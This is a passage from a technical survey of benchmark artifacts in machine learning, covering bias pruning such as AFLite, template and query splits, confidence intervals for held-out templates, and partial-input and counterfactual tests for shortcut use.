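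Such features can also leak the answer by mistake. One of the team's features for CV-Bench records how often the held-out question's correct answer occurs in the training data for the same pair of objects. Suppose the answer for a pair is "left" 80% of the time and "right" 20%. A value of 0.8 then reveals that the answer is "left", and 0.2 reveals that it is "right". The forest could get both right even though nothing in the question distinguishes them. The team excluded this feature from its reported scores, but it shows how easily an audit can overstate a benchmark's flaws.

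### Iterative pruning and AFLite

Both versions also give each question a bias score, which is higher when the held-out model predicts its answer well. Iterative Bias Pruning deletes a small batch of questions with the highest scores, retrains the diagnostic on the rest, and repeats. It stops when it has deleted a set number of questions or when no score is above a chosen limit.

Rescoring the questions matters because each deletion changes the patterns. If pruning removes most of the counting questions with the answer "2", then "3" may become the most common answer, and questions with that answer, which were hard to guess before, would become easy.

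The method derives from AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of commonsense questions. An earlier filter needed many spare candidates for each item and a newly trained language model in every round. AFLite needs neither, because it uses a language model once to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. *WinoGrande* first trained that language model on 6,000 of its 53,000 items, then discarded those 6,000.

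AFLite next splits the embedded items at random many times. Each time, it trains a linear classifier on one part and predicts the labels of the rest. An item's predictability score is the share of its held-out predictions that are correct, so an item with 45 correct predictions out of 50 scores 0.9. AFLite deletes the items with the highest scores, then repeats the process with the remaining ones.

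*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it on SNLI, the crowd-written set of sentence pairs. The accuracy of the language model RoBERTa fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data. The smaller training set can't explain this drop, because accuracy was still 88.3% with a random subset of the same size. Deleting the same number of items in a single pass with one model lowered accuracy only to 72.1%, so the repeated scoring contributed substantially to the drop. A version of RoBERTa that read only the second sentence fell from 72.0% to 48.5% on the filtered data.

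Some evidence suggests that AFLite removed misleading patterns and not only easy items. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a less strictly filtered version of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that look similar but don't follow from each other. Its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% on one of the three kinds of pair and from 21.7% to 38.5% on another. However, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% on the strictly filtered data, and they acknowledge that the filter may delete items that are simply easy.

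This problem is less serious for the Test-set Stress-Test. AFLite's classifiers receive information about the whole item, so an answer may be predictable because of an artifact or because the question is easy. Brown and colleagues withhold the video, so the answers they find predictable can at least be predicted without it.

shash42 raises another objection to both methods, which is that deleting questions a model gets right also deletes its lucky guesses. He imagines a designer who keeps only the 30% of questions that a model got wrong. The model now scores 0%, but if its errors were random, an equally good new model would score 70%. Errors are never completely random, so the real effect is smaller. Still, a fair test of a pruned benchmark needs a model that played no part in choosing which questions to delete.

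### VSI-Bench-Debiased

Brown and colleagues also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, a reduced version of VSI-Bench. The first version of their paper described it as a product of Iterative Bias Pruning, but the current version describes it as a pilot made with handwritten filters. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

On the remaining questions, the blind score of the trained LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, while its score with the video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When the team instead removed a random 54% of the questions, the gap still averaged 12.4 points over ten trials. The table shows the same comparison for seven models.

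| Model | With video, original | With video, reduced | Gap to blind, original | Gap to blind, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 58.3 | 19.2 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained | 57.1 | 48.7 | 12.4 | 16.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 45.3 | 38.4 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 44.0 | 37.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 | 41.5 | 11.1 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 37.0 | 31.9 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
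| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9 | 29.6 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

The gap widened most for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial questions about video, and for the trained LLaVA-Video-7B. It changed by at most 2.2 points for the others. One would expect this if the deleted questions contained patterns that a model has to learn before it can use them. InternVL3-9B also moved from fifth place to third in the ranking.

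The gap is wider partly because a lower blind score leaves more questions for the video to help with. On the full benchmark, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B misses 55.3 points without the video, and adding the video recovers 12.4 of them, or 22%. On the reduced version, it misses 68.0 and recovers 16.7, or 25%. By this measure, the reduced version is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than the gaps suggest. Comparing it with random removal doesn't control for this effect, because removing questions at random leaves the blind score unchanged.

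The published averages also imply scores for the deleted questions. The trained model scored 57.1% on all 5,130 questions and 48.7% on the 2,362 that remain, so it must have scored about 64% on the deleted ones. The same calculation gives about 56% for the blind version. Video therefore still raised the score on the deleted questions by almost 9 points, so many of them did test vision to some extent.

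### What the deletions cost

The filters removed far more questions of some types than of others.

| Question type | Original | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative direction, medium | 378 | 54 | 86% |
| Relative direction, hard | 373 | 116 | 69% |
| Object size | 953 | 353 | 63% |
| Relative distance | 710 | 310 | 56% |
| Object counting | 565 | 251 | 56% |
| Appearance order | 618 | 318 | 49% |
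| Absolute distance | 834 | 434 | 48% |
| Route planning | 194 | 114 | 41% |
| Room size | 288 | 200 | 31% |
| Relative direction, easy | 217 | 212 | 2% |

Easy direction questions, which ask only whether something is to the left or right, grew from 4% of the benchmark to 9%. Medium ones, which add "back" as an option, shrank from 7% to 2%. An overall score on the reduced version therefore measures a different mix of skills, which may explain some of the changes in ranking. With only 54 medium questions left, a model's accuracy on them has a standard error of 6 or 7 points.

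The changed mix doesn't explain the wider gap, however. When the team removed the same number of each type at random, the gap was again 12.4.

Automated pruning worked less well than the hand-written filters. Brown and colleagues based the pruning on the random forest's scores and measured the gap for the trained LLaVA-Video-7B.

| Method | Questions removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
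| Automated, multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Automated, the same share of every type | 54% | 14.1 |
| Automated, the same number of each type as the hand-written filters | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

In the second row, the average bias score fell steadily during pruning, but the gap didn't change. Removing the highest scores always lowers the average, so a designer can't tell from the bias scores alone whether the benchmark has improved.

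The team also tried automated pruning on MMMU. Deleting 100 of its 900 questions raised another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random deletions of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8, so the small rise could easily be due to chance. This agrees with the stress test, in which the team had found no learnable pattern on MMMU to remove.

The choice of diagnostic strongly affects which questions are removed. The language-model version removed 200 VSI-Bench questions and the random forest removed 1,000, but the two sets had only 68 questions in common. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 39. The forest removed 31% of the object-size questions, and the language model removed 0.4%. One likely reason is that the team ranked questions for the language model by how much training had raised its score on them. Qwen2-7B could probably estimate the size of a dishwasher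 before this training, so its score on such questions rose little.

Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, a language model of similar size, also changed the result. About 60% of the 1,000 most biased questions were the same for both models. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

*Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) keeps all the questions but reweights them. It measures how strongly a model's score on VSI-Bench depends on factors the benchmark isn't meant to test, such as the source of the video, the kind of object and the value of the correct answer. Because these factors overlap, it checks whether each still matters after controlling for the others. The value of the correct answer and the kind of object still had strong effects, while several other apparent effects disappeared. Reweighting the questions to cancel the remaining effects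 substantially changed the ranking of models.

Weighting keeps every question but doesn't add any evidence. If only a few counting questions have an answer above 5, giving them more weight makes the overall score depend heavily on those few.

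## Holding out instances or whole templates

Besides pruning a benchmark, a designer can limit what a model gains from a generator's patterns by controlling how much the test items share with the training items. An instance split tests the model on new items from templates used in training, while a template split reserves whole templates for the test set.

### Three levels of novelty

A test set can contain new instances, new templates, or items from a different generator. The table shows which conclusions a high score supports in each case.

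| What is new | What a high score supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | The model did more than recall test items | A separate rule for each template, or any pattern in the sampling |
| Templates | What the model learned applies beyond the templates it trained on | Patterns that all the templates share |
| Generator | The model doesn't depend on one program's sampling choices | Patterns that both generators share |

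New templates still contain the patterns that come from code shared by every template. The majority vote on matrix options, for example, works even when the rules are unfamiliar. A different generator can expose these patterns, as when BERT failed on logic problems from another sampler. But patterns that follow from the task itself, such as the link between the number of rules and the answer, can remain even when the generator changes.

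It also matters which part of an item is new. EQA v1's test houses were new, but nearly all its test questions also occurred in training, so a model that used only the questions had seen almost all of its test inputs in training.

### Twenty templates of 500 instances

Suppose a benchmark has 20 templates with 500 yes/no instances each, and half the answers in each template are "yes". One template is "Ann has [a] apples and buys [b] more. Does she have more than [c]?" Another is "[a] birds sit in a tree and [b] fly away. Are more than [c] left?" A system learns to recognise each template by its fixed words and stores one formula for it, such as a + b > c for the apples and a − b > c for the birds.

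An instance split might put 400 instances of each template in the training set and 100 in the test set. The system recognises every template and gets all 2,000 test items right.

A template split might use ten templates for training and the other ten for testing. One of the test templates is "[a] people are on a bus and [b] get off. Are more than [c] still on it?" The formula for the birds would also work here, but the system can't connect the new words with that formula, so it has to guess and scores about 50% on the 5,000 test items.

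A system that understood the stories would score 100% on both splits, so only the template split distinguishes it from the first system. But the first system's formulas are correct, and it doesn't exploit any artifact. A low score on new templates therefore shows that a model learned something narrow, but not that it used a shortcut.

### Splitting database questions by query

A real system with this weakness appears in research on text-to-SQL, where a model translates a question into a SQL database query. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of dividing the data. In the usual question split, each question occurs in only one set, but its query can occur in both with different names filled in. A model might train on a question about who teaches one course and then be tested on a differently worded question about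 who teaches another. The paper's query split replaces the names with variables and puts all questions that share the resulting query in the same set.

They also built a simple system that chooses a query template from the training set and fills its slots with words from the question. By design, it can't produce a new kind of query. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of a neural network that writes the query word by word and can copy names from the question.

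| Data set | Questions per distinct query | Template system, question split | Template system, query split | Network, question split | Network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| ATIS | 5.6 | 46 | 0 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 52 | 0 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 57 | 0 | 71 | 20 |
| Academic | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

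On Advising, a set of questions about university courses, the template system beat the network by 10 points on the question split and scored zero on the query split. The Academic dataset has almost no repeated queries, so its two splits are nearly the same test.

The network's errors on Advising suggest that it had also learned to choose from a list. On the query split, 675 of its 705 answers were wrong but matched another query in the data set except for the names. On ATIS, a data set of flight questions, only 68 of 347 answers were of this kind, and the network more often produced new combinations.

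Whether two queries count as the same template depends on which details the designer ignores. Queries for the rivers that cross Florida and the cities in Alabama have the same structure but use different tables and columns. The query split treats them as different, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. GeoQuery's 246 distinct queries have only 98 structures. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) uses a stricter split that masks table and column names as well as values.

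*Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes another split, in which the test databases don't appear in training. This makes the tables new, but the queries can still have familiar structures. Neither split is stricter in every respect.

### The statistical price of few templates

A template split leaves fewer independent test cases than its number of items suggests. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the test contains ten held-out templates, the standard error of the average is about

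0.2/√10 ≈ 0.063,

however many instances each template has. If the model averages 70%, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on templates of this kind runs from about 56% to 84%.

More instances hardly help. With m templates of n instances each, the squared standard error is

σ²/m + v/(mn),

where σ is the standard deviation between templates and v is the average variance of a single answer within a template. When the average accuracy is 70% and σ is 0.2, v is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.2² = 0.17. The standard error is then 0.070 with 20 instances per template and 0.064 with 500. A developer who treated the 5,000 items as independent would calculate 0.0065, about a tenth of the true value.

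This uncertainty concerns other templates that the designer could have written. The model's accuracy on the ten chosen templates is known much more precisely.

A designer can reduce this error by training the model twice, holding out each half of the templates in turn, so that all 20 contribute to the result. The standard error then falls to about 0.045, or slightly more if the two training runs tend to err in the same direction. When comparing two models, the designer can also calculate the difference between their scores on each template. If the same templates are hard for both models, these differences vary less than the scores. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of their average over 10 held-out templates is 0.016.

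### PHYRE's two tests

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) is a set of physics puzzles with both kinds of split. In each puzzle, an agent places one ball (PHYRE-B) or two (PHYRE-2B) in a simulated two-dimensional scene so that, for example, a green ball ends up touching a blue wall. Each version has 25 templates of 100 puzzles each.

According to the 2022 paper *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, PHYRE-B's within-template split trains on 80% of each template's puzzles and tests on the rest, while its cross-template split trains on 20 templates and tests on the other five. Bakhtin and colleagues made ten versions of each split.

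An agent gets up to 100 attempts at a puzzle. Its score is a weighted average of the percentage of puzzles it solves within k attempts, with a weight of log(k + 1) − log(k) for each k. The first ten attempts carry about half of the total weight. The table gives the average score and its standard deviation over the ten splits. The trained agent is a neural network that takes the scene as input and predicts which placements will solve the puzzle.

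| Puzzles | Agent | Within templates | Across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball | Random | 13.7 ± 0.5 | 13.0 ± 5.0 |
| One ball | Trained | 77.6 ± 1.1 | 36.8 ± 9.7 |
| Two balls | Random | 3.6 ± 0.6 | 2.6 ± 1.5 |
| Two balls | Trained | 67.8 ± 1.5 | 23.2 ± 9.1 |

The random agent did about equally well on both one-ball tests, so harder puzzles probably don't explain why the trained agent's score fell by half. Most of what it had learned apparently applied only to familiar templates.

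The random agent also shows that holding out whole templates makes scores less precise. It learns nothing, and both tests contain 500 puzzles, but its score varied ten times as much in the cross-template test. The extra variation must come from which five templates each split held out. The trained agent's five-template averages had a standard deviation of 9.7 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 9.7 × √5, or 22 points, between individual templates. This is close to the 0.2 assumed in the earlier example, though the estimate is rough because the training templates also changed from split to split.

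Another version of the trained agent kept updating its network after each puzzle in the test. It scored 56.2 ± 10.5 on new one-ball templates. The team compared agents on each split separately, so they could still establish that it was better than the others. But this is a different test, because a template is no longer new once the agent has practised on some of its puzzles. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), a review, notes that even later systems often needed ten or more attempts on new templates.

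For a model that hasn't trained on PHYRE, the two tests are equivalent. *DeepPHY* (2025), which tests models that handle images and text, therefore combines them into one set of 1,000 puzzles. This is reasonable, but developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't be sure that PHYRE's templates are new to a given model.

### CLOSURE and new combinations of familiar phrases

Accuracy may also drop on new templates because they require a skill the training data doesn't cover. A model trained on CLEVR, for instance, might fail on "Are all the balls small?" because no CLEVR question requires it to check a whole group. That failure would reflect a limit of the training data and would be weak evidence about whether the model had relied on shortcuts.

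In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) designed a test to avoid this problem. CLEVR questions describe objects by position ("left of the cube") or by a shared property ("the same size as the cube"), but some question structures use only descriptions by position. The team put shared-property descriptions into those structures, so the new questions combined familiar parts in ways that never occurred in CLEVR. They made seven tests of 3,600 questions each about ordinary CLEVR images.

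For each test, the team also measured accuracy on the most similar CLEVR questions. The table gives the results for MAC, which receives the question and image directly, and NS-VQA, which translates the question into a program and runs it with fixed code. NS-VQA scored 100% on all the similar CLEVR questions.

| New combination | MAC, similar CLEVR questions | MAC, new questions | NS-VQA, new questions |
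|---|---|---|---|
| Shared property, then position | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| Position, then shared property | 98.8 | 76.8 | 97.3 |
| Comparing two objects | 99.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 |
| Comparing, with a position | 98.9 | 66.2 | 95.4 |
| Counting with "or" | 95.3 | 75.2 | 69.5 |
| Counting with "or" and a position | 91.6 | 70.4 | 50.4 |
| Position "and" shared property | 98.9 | 63.7 | 33.3 |

MAC lost at least 20 points on six of the seven tests. Its 65.3% on comparisons is only about 15 points above guessing, because those questions have yes/no answers. FiLM, another model with a high CLEVR score, got 34.4% on the first counting test. The team limited the counting answers to 1, 2 and 3 and made them equally common, so always giving the same one would score about 33%.

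They used the same restriction for the similar CLEVR counting questions, so the answer distribution can't explain the drop. While doing this, they found another artifact in CLEVR. Its questions that combine "or" with a description by position never have the answer 0 because of how the generator works.

Some of the new questions are ambiguous in English. For example, if a question asks for the number of cubes or cylinders that are the same size as a red object, the size condition could apply to only the cylinders or to both shapes. But the similar CLEVR questions have the same ambiguity, and MAC answered 95.3% of them correctly, so it had learned the intended reading for those questions.

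The strongest evidence that a model can learn the necessary skills from CLEVR comes from one the team designed, which assembles small neural networks according to a question's program. When given the correct programs, it came within 1.3 points of its score on similar CLEVR questions in six of the seven tests. It had trained only on CLEVR, so the training data were enough for it to learn to carry out most of the new combinations. The data may not have been enough for it to learn to translate the new sentences into programs, since it did much worse on three of the tests when it had to produce the programs itself.

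Training on a few examples of each new kind of question also helped considerably. The team added 36 of each kind to the training data, 252 in total, and repeated them many times. MAC's score rose from 63.7% to 93.0% on the last test in the table and from 65.3% to 80.7% on the first comparison test. MAC had therefore already learned much of what it needed. The later scores measure performance on new instances of question types it had already seen.

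Over ten training runs, the standard deviation of MAC's accuracy was only 0.11 points on ordinary CLEVR but 25 points on the last test in the table. Models with similar CLEVR accuracy could therefore have learned quite different ways of answering. A score from a single training run would be unreliable here, even with many templates.

### Choosing templates that need only taught operations

CLOSURE suggests a way to choose which templates to hold out. The designer lists the operations in each template's program, then holds out only templates whose operations all occur in several training templates. For example, a model could learn counting from "How many red things are there?" and position from "What color is the thing left of the cube?" The designer could then test it on "How many things are left of the cube?"

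A random split doesn't guarantee that the training set contains every part of SQL that the held-out queries need. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues assigned queries to training and test sets at random, so their near-zero scores could mean either that models failed to combine familiar parts or that they had never learned a part. Holding out only queries whose parts all appear in training would avoid this ambiguity. For example, a model trained on questions about which courses a professor teaches and which courses meet on Fridays has learned every part it needs to find that professor's Friday courses.

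Where templates have no programs, a designer can group them by skill. *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (2021) sorts 75 physics task templates into 15 groups, such as rolling, falling and bouncing. Holding out one template from each group would leave others for training on that skill. But the groups are broad, so two rolling tasks may still require different knowledge.

To check whether the selection worked, the designer can compare the held-out templates with similar familiar ones, as in CLOSURE, and see whether the held-out ones are inherently harder. The designer can also train a second model on some instances of the held-out templates. If that model fails too, the templates may be too hard for it regardless of the split.

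Training on more kinds of task may also help a model with new ones. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates machine-learning research tasks, found that developing agents' prompts on a wider range of tasks improved the agents' performance, even in subject areas held out completely.

### What fresh seeds leave untested

Many recent benchmarks rely on fresh seeds, which provide only new instances. *BeyondBench* has 44 tasks, each with more than 10¹⁵ possible instances. It calculates that a new instance has less than a one in a thousand chance of matching any in a training set of 10¹² instances. It states that this protects only against memorising exact instances, and it counts learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning.

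That is fair if the strategy solves the whole task, as a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle does. But a task can have many instances and still require little learning. One task is to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another, with n between 4 and 12. Any valid arrangement counts, so a model that had memorised one for each of the nine board sizes could solve every instance that starts with an empty board.

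In *ShapeCodeBench* (2026), a model sees a picture of circles and squares and writes a program to redraw it. The paper states the limit more explicitly, saying that fresh seeds reduce the risk from leaked instances but do "not prevent models from learning the generator distribution". Such learning has probably had little effect on the scores so far, because the best language model reproduced only 2.7% of the pictures exactly. The risk would grow if developers trained models on the generator, which the paper suggests as a future use.

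A designer can make an instance split stricter by using different slot values in the training and test instances. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trains agents on generated Linux security tasks and checks them on generated tasks that share none of the training values. Its final evaluation uses 12 fixed scenarios and records whether the training generators covered each type, which they did for ten. Reporting this for every test item lets readers see how much of a score comes from familiar kinds of task, but the other two scenarios are too few to measure performance on new kinds.

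### Measuring the distance from the training data

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, replaced the choice between old and new templates with a measure of distance. They listed about 7 million short arithmetic programs with one input, x, and up to six operations. A model receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a program that produces them. The team measured the distance between two programs in structure and, separately, in the shape of their output curves.

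They first changed only how often each kind of program appeared. One sampler spread its programs evenly over structures, another over output curves, and a third was designed for variety in both. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved with its first program.

| Training sampler | Test: structures | Test: curves | Test: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures | 18.4 | 13.2 | 15.5 |
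| Curves | 10.6 | 30.5 | 9.9 |
| Both | 19.5 | 18.9 | 19.3 |

The model trained on varied curves looks like the best of the three by 11 points on test problems from its own sampler, but it solves only about 10% of problems from the other samplers. Differences in difficulty probably don't explain the drop, because the model trained on variety in both scored about 19% on every test set. A completely new generator would be a harder test, since all three samplers use the same kinds of program.

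The team then trained models on the 80% of programs closest to the centre of each distance measure and tested them on the rest. Accuracy stayed at 13.1% with new output curves but fell from 18.8% to 13.0% with new structures. So a model could match an unfamiliar curve if the program had a familiar structure, but it had more trouble writing programs with unfamiliar structures.

Part of that drop may come from difficulty, since programs with unusual structures can be longer or harder to infer. Testing a model trained on such programs would show how much. Voigt and colleagues also used small models, with at most eight layers, that wrote no intermediate reasoning. Their results may not apply to current reasoning models, which can try out a program and revise it before answering.

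## What partial-input tests detect and miss

Designers can check a benchmark with partial-input tests whether or not it holds out whole templates. The cases so far have used six kinds of test, which differ in their inputs and training data, so a benchmark can pass one and fail another.

### Six tests compared

| Test | What it receives | What it learns from | What it can find | What it usually misses |
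|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Nothing, or the type of question | Training answers | Uneven answer frequencies | Clues in the rest of the wording |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | The question | Training questions and answers | Repeated questions with a usual answer | Patterns across differently worded questions |
| Trained question-only model | The question | Training items without images | Clues in words and their combinations | Patterns that occur only in the test set |
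| Option-only model | The answer options | Training items without questions, or only pretraining | Odd or typical options | Clues that depend on the question |
| Prompted blind model | The question and any options | Only pretraining | Questions answerable from general knowledge, leaked items | Patterns specific to the generator |
| Cross-validated probe | The question and any options | The rest of the test set | Patterns within the released test | Patterns too rare to learn from a small test |

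Comparing several tests can show how fine-grained a pattern is. On EQA v1, a lookup came within 2 points of the trained bag-of-words model, so the lookup exploited nearly all of the pattern the model found.

A nearest-neighbour baseline is a partial-input test only if it ignores part of the input. The one in *VQA* (2015) finds the four training questions most similar to the test question, picks the one whose image is most similar to the test image, and copies its answer. Because it uses the image, its score doesn't measure how well the question alone predicts the answer.

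Prompting a blind model and training one can also lead to different conclusions about a benchmark. Without training, the language model that Brown and colleagues used for their Test-set Stress-Test scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both about chance. Training on the other folds added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. Prompting alone would have made the two benchmarks look equally hard to exploit.

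In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only, 3-billion-parameter model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, without the X-rays, it beat all the leading image models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The same team prompted four leading models with questions from six other benchmarks, leaving out the images without saying so. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. But when the team told one of them, GPT-5.1, that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did markedly worse. The score from prompting a model without images therefore depends on the prompt, and a low score may only mean that the model became more cautious.

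The 70% to 80% figure also makes the benchmarks look worse than they are, because it doesn't subtract chance. On a four-option test, a model that scores 60% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 25/60, or 42%, of its accuracy.

### Why a score at chance is weak evidence

If x is the visible part of an item and a is the answer, the best possible accuracy from x alone is Σ max P(x, a), where the sum runs over all values of x and the maximum over the answers. A model may fall short of this limit because it had too few training examples or because it can't make the necessary comparison, like a matrix solver that scores each option separately. Apart from sampling error, its score is therefore only a lower bound on how accurately the answer can be predicted from x.

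Test results also depend on the scoring rule. On MMMU, training lowered the score of the Stress-Test's language model by 0.7 points when Brown and colleagues scored the probability it gave to the correct option, but raised it by 5.4 points when they counted how often its top choice was correct.

When a partial-input model fails on a benchmark, that failure can mislead designers who use the model as a filter. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* gives the example of SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark whose creators chose answer options to fool a group of simple classifiers, including partial-input ones. BERT, a stronger model that received the full items, then solved it easily. The filter had made the test hard for those classifiers, but not for every model that might exploit a pattern.

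### A clue split between the question and the image

Even a perfect partial-input model misses a clue that requires both parts of the input. Suppose a generator draws 250 pictures of a cube to the left of a sphere, with a lamp shining from the left. To balance the answers, it adds a mirror image of each picture, with the cube and the lamp on the right. It then asks "Is the cube left of the sphere?" and "Is the cube right of the sphere?" about every picture, which makes 1,000 items.

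| Direction in the question | Direction of the light | Answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | 250 |
| Left | Right | No | 250 |
| Right | Left | No | 250 |
| Right | Right | Yes | 250 |

The answer is "no" exactly when the two directions differ, a condition known in logic as the exclusive-or of the two clues.

The answer to each question is "yes" for half of the pictures, so a question-only model can't beat 50%. Each picture has one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so an image-only model can't beat 50% either. But a model that receives both can score 100% by comparing the word "left" or "right" with the direction of the light, without finding the cube.

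A model given only the question or only the picture would also score 50% on a sound version of this test, with the light direction chosen at random, because the answer would still depend on comparing the two. A designer therefore can't use these scores to tell the flawed test from the sound one. The designer could find the flaw by hiding something else, for example by covering the cube and sphere but leaving the lighting visible. A model trained on the questions and these covered pictures could still score 100%.

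### Split clues in SNLI and VQA v2

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* demonstrates the problem with altered versions of SNLI, a crowd-written set of sentence pairs. In one version, each item appears three times, with its first sentence replaced by the word "Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction", which is also the label. A model that reads only the second sentence performs at chance because it receives the same sentence with all three labels, but a model that reads only the first gets every item right. This is a reason to test every part of an item. Thomason and colleagues recommended doing so for tasks that combine language and vision, and *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark of questions about images, includes one test without the image and another without the question.

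In another version, the team hid the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. The rows below are the code words in the first sentence, and the columns are those in the second.

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so the two code words together determine the label, though neither alone gives any information about it. This is the exclusive-or example with three labels. If the data consist only of these nine pairs, a test on either sentence alone gives chance accuracy.

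The team then looked in the real SNLI for a clue split between the two sentences. A BERT model scored 70.1% from the second sentence alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the first sentence. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the items the first model got wrong. With both full sentences, BERT scored 88.3%.

In one example, the added word "camera" helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, since people in the training data often smile at cameras. The team calls this an artifact because the word seems useless to a person. That is debatable, because a camera is weak evidence that someone is posing, so some of the 15% may be a sensible use of very little context.

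In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2, a set of human-written questions about photographs, for clues split between the question and the image. They listed the words in each question and the objects that a detector found in its image, then looked for combinations that usually went with one answer. For example, when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" 98% of the time. They found about 1.12 million of these rules, and about 90% combined words with objects. Many of the rules overlap, so the share of distinct shortcuts that need both the question and the image may not be 90%.

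A classifier built from these rules scored 42.3%, about the same as a question-only model (44.1%). The classifier ignores word order and object positions, so when a picture has a racket in the foreground, it can't identify which sport someone is playing in the background.

### Why a score above chance doesn't show use

A full-input model may not need the shortcut that a partial-input model uses. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person learning a task from examples, who has to rely on artifacts if part of each example is missing but may learn the task properly from complete ones.

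Accuracy scores alone can't establish how often a model given the full input uses a shortcut. In one experiment on SNLI, RoBERTa scored 70% when given only the second sentence of each pair and 91% when given both. The full-input model must therefore have been right, and the partial-input model wrong, on at least 21% of all items. Both were right on between 61% and 70% of the items, and the full-input model could have used the shortcut on all of these or on none.

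Their edited items narrow this range, since RoBERTa usually changed its answer when an edit changed the label. Its 42% on items changed from "neutral" to "entailment" comes from only 50 items, with a standard error of about 7 points, but is still far below the 76% to 90% on the other changes. They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is.

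In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test by replacing one part of an item with the corresponding part of another item chosen at random. The two parts are then usually unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". If it keeps its answer, it probably relied on the part that stayed.

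On MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, the best partial-input model scored 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common answer. Full-input models trained on MNLI changed their answers after only 47% to 82% of the swaps. On three reading-comprehension data sets, partial-input models beat the most common answer by even more, 32 to 71 points, but full-input models changed their answers more than 95% of the time. A partial-input score was therefore a poor guide to how much full-input models ignored the rest of the item.

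Ordinary accuracy was no better as a guide. T5-large scored 89.3% on MNLI but changed its answer after only 71.5% of the swaps. Adding swapped pairs to its training data raised that rate to 99.7% but left its accuracy at 89.3%.

A small gap between full and partial scores can also come from how the model answers. Balepur and colleagues found that on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini scored about the same with and without the questions when it answered immediately. The gap widened noticeably when it could reason first, so the questions were useful, but the model had to reason to use them.

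### Tests that can show use

To show that a model uses a clue, researchers have to change the clue and see whether the model's answers change. The table applies four tests to two hypothetical models in the cube-and-sphere example. One model compares the question with the light, and the other finds the objects.

| Test | Model that uses the light | Model that finds the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original items | 100% | 100% |
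| Answers that change when a random picture replaces the original | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy after moving the light but not the objects | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new pictures with the light direction chosen at random | 50% | 100% |

Swapping in a random picture changes the light and the objects together, so it shows only that the model uses the picture in some way. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their test, because a model that only checks whether two sentences share words would do well on it. They also had to drop SNLI because so many of its sentences describe "a man" or "a woman" that only 70% of the random pairs they checked were neutral.

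*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. It moves one clue within the record of a run and leaves the error in place, so a change in the judge's answer must come from moving the clue. It also measures accuracy, which can reveal a judge that gets confused when the clue moves, even if its answer doesn't follow the clue to the new position.

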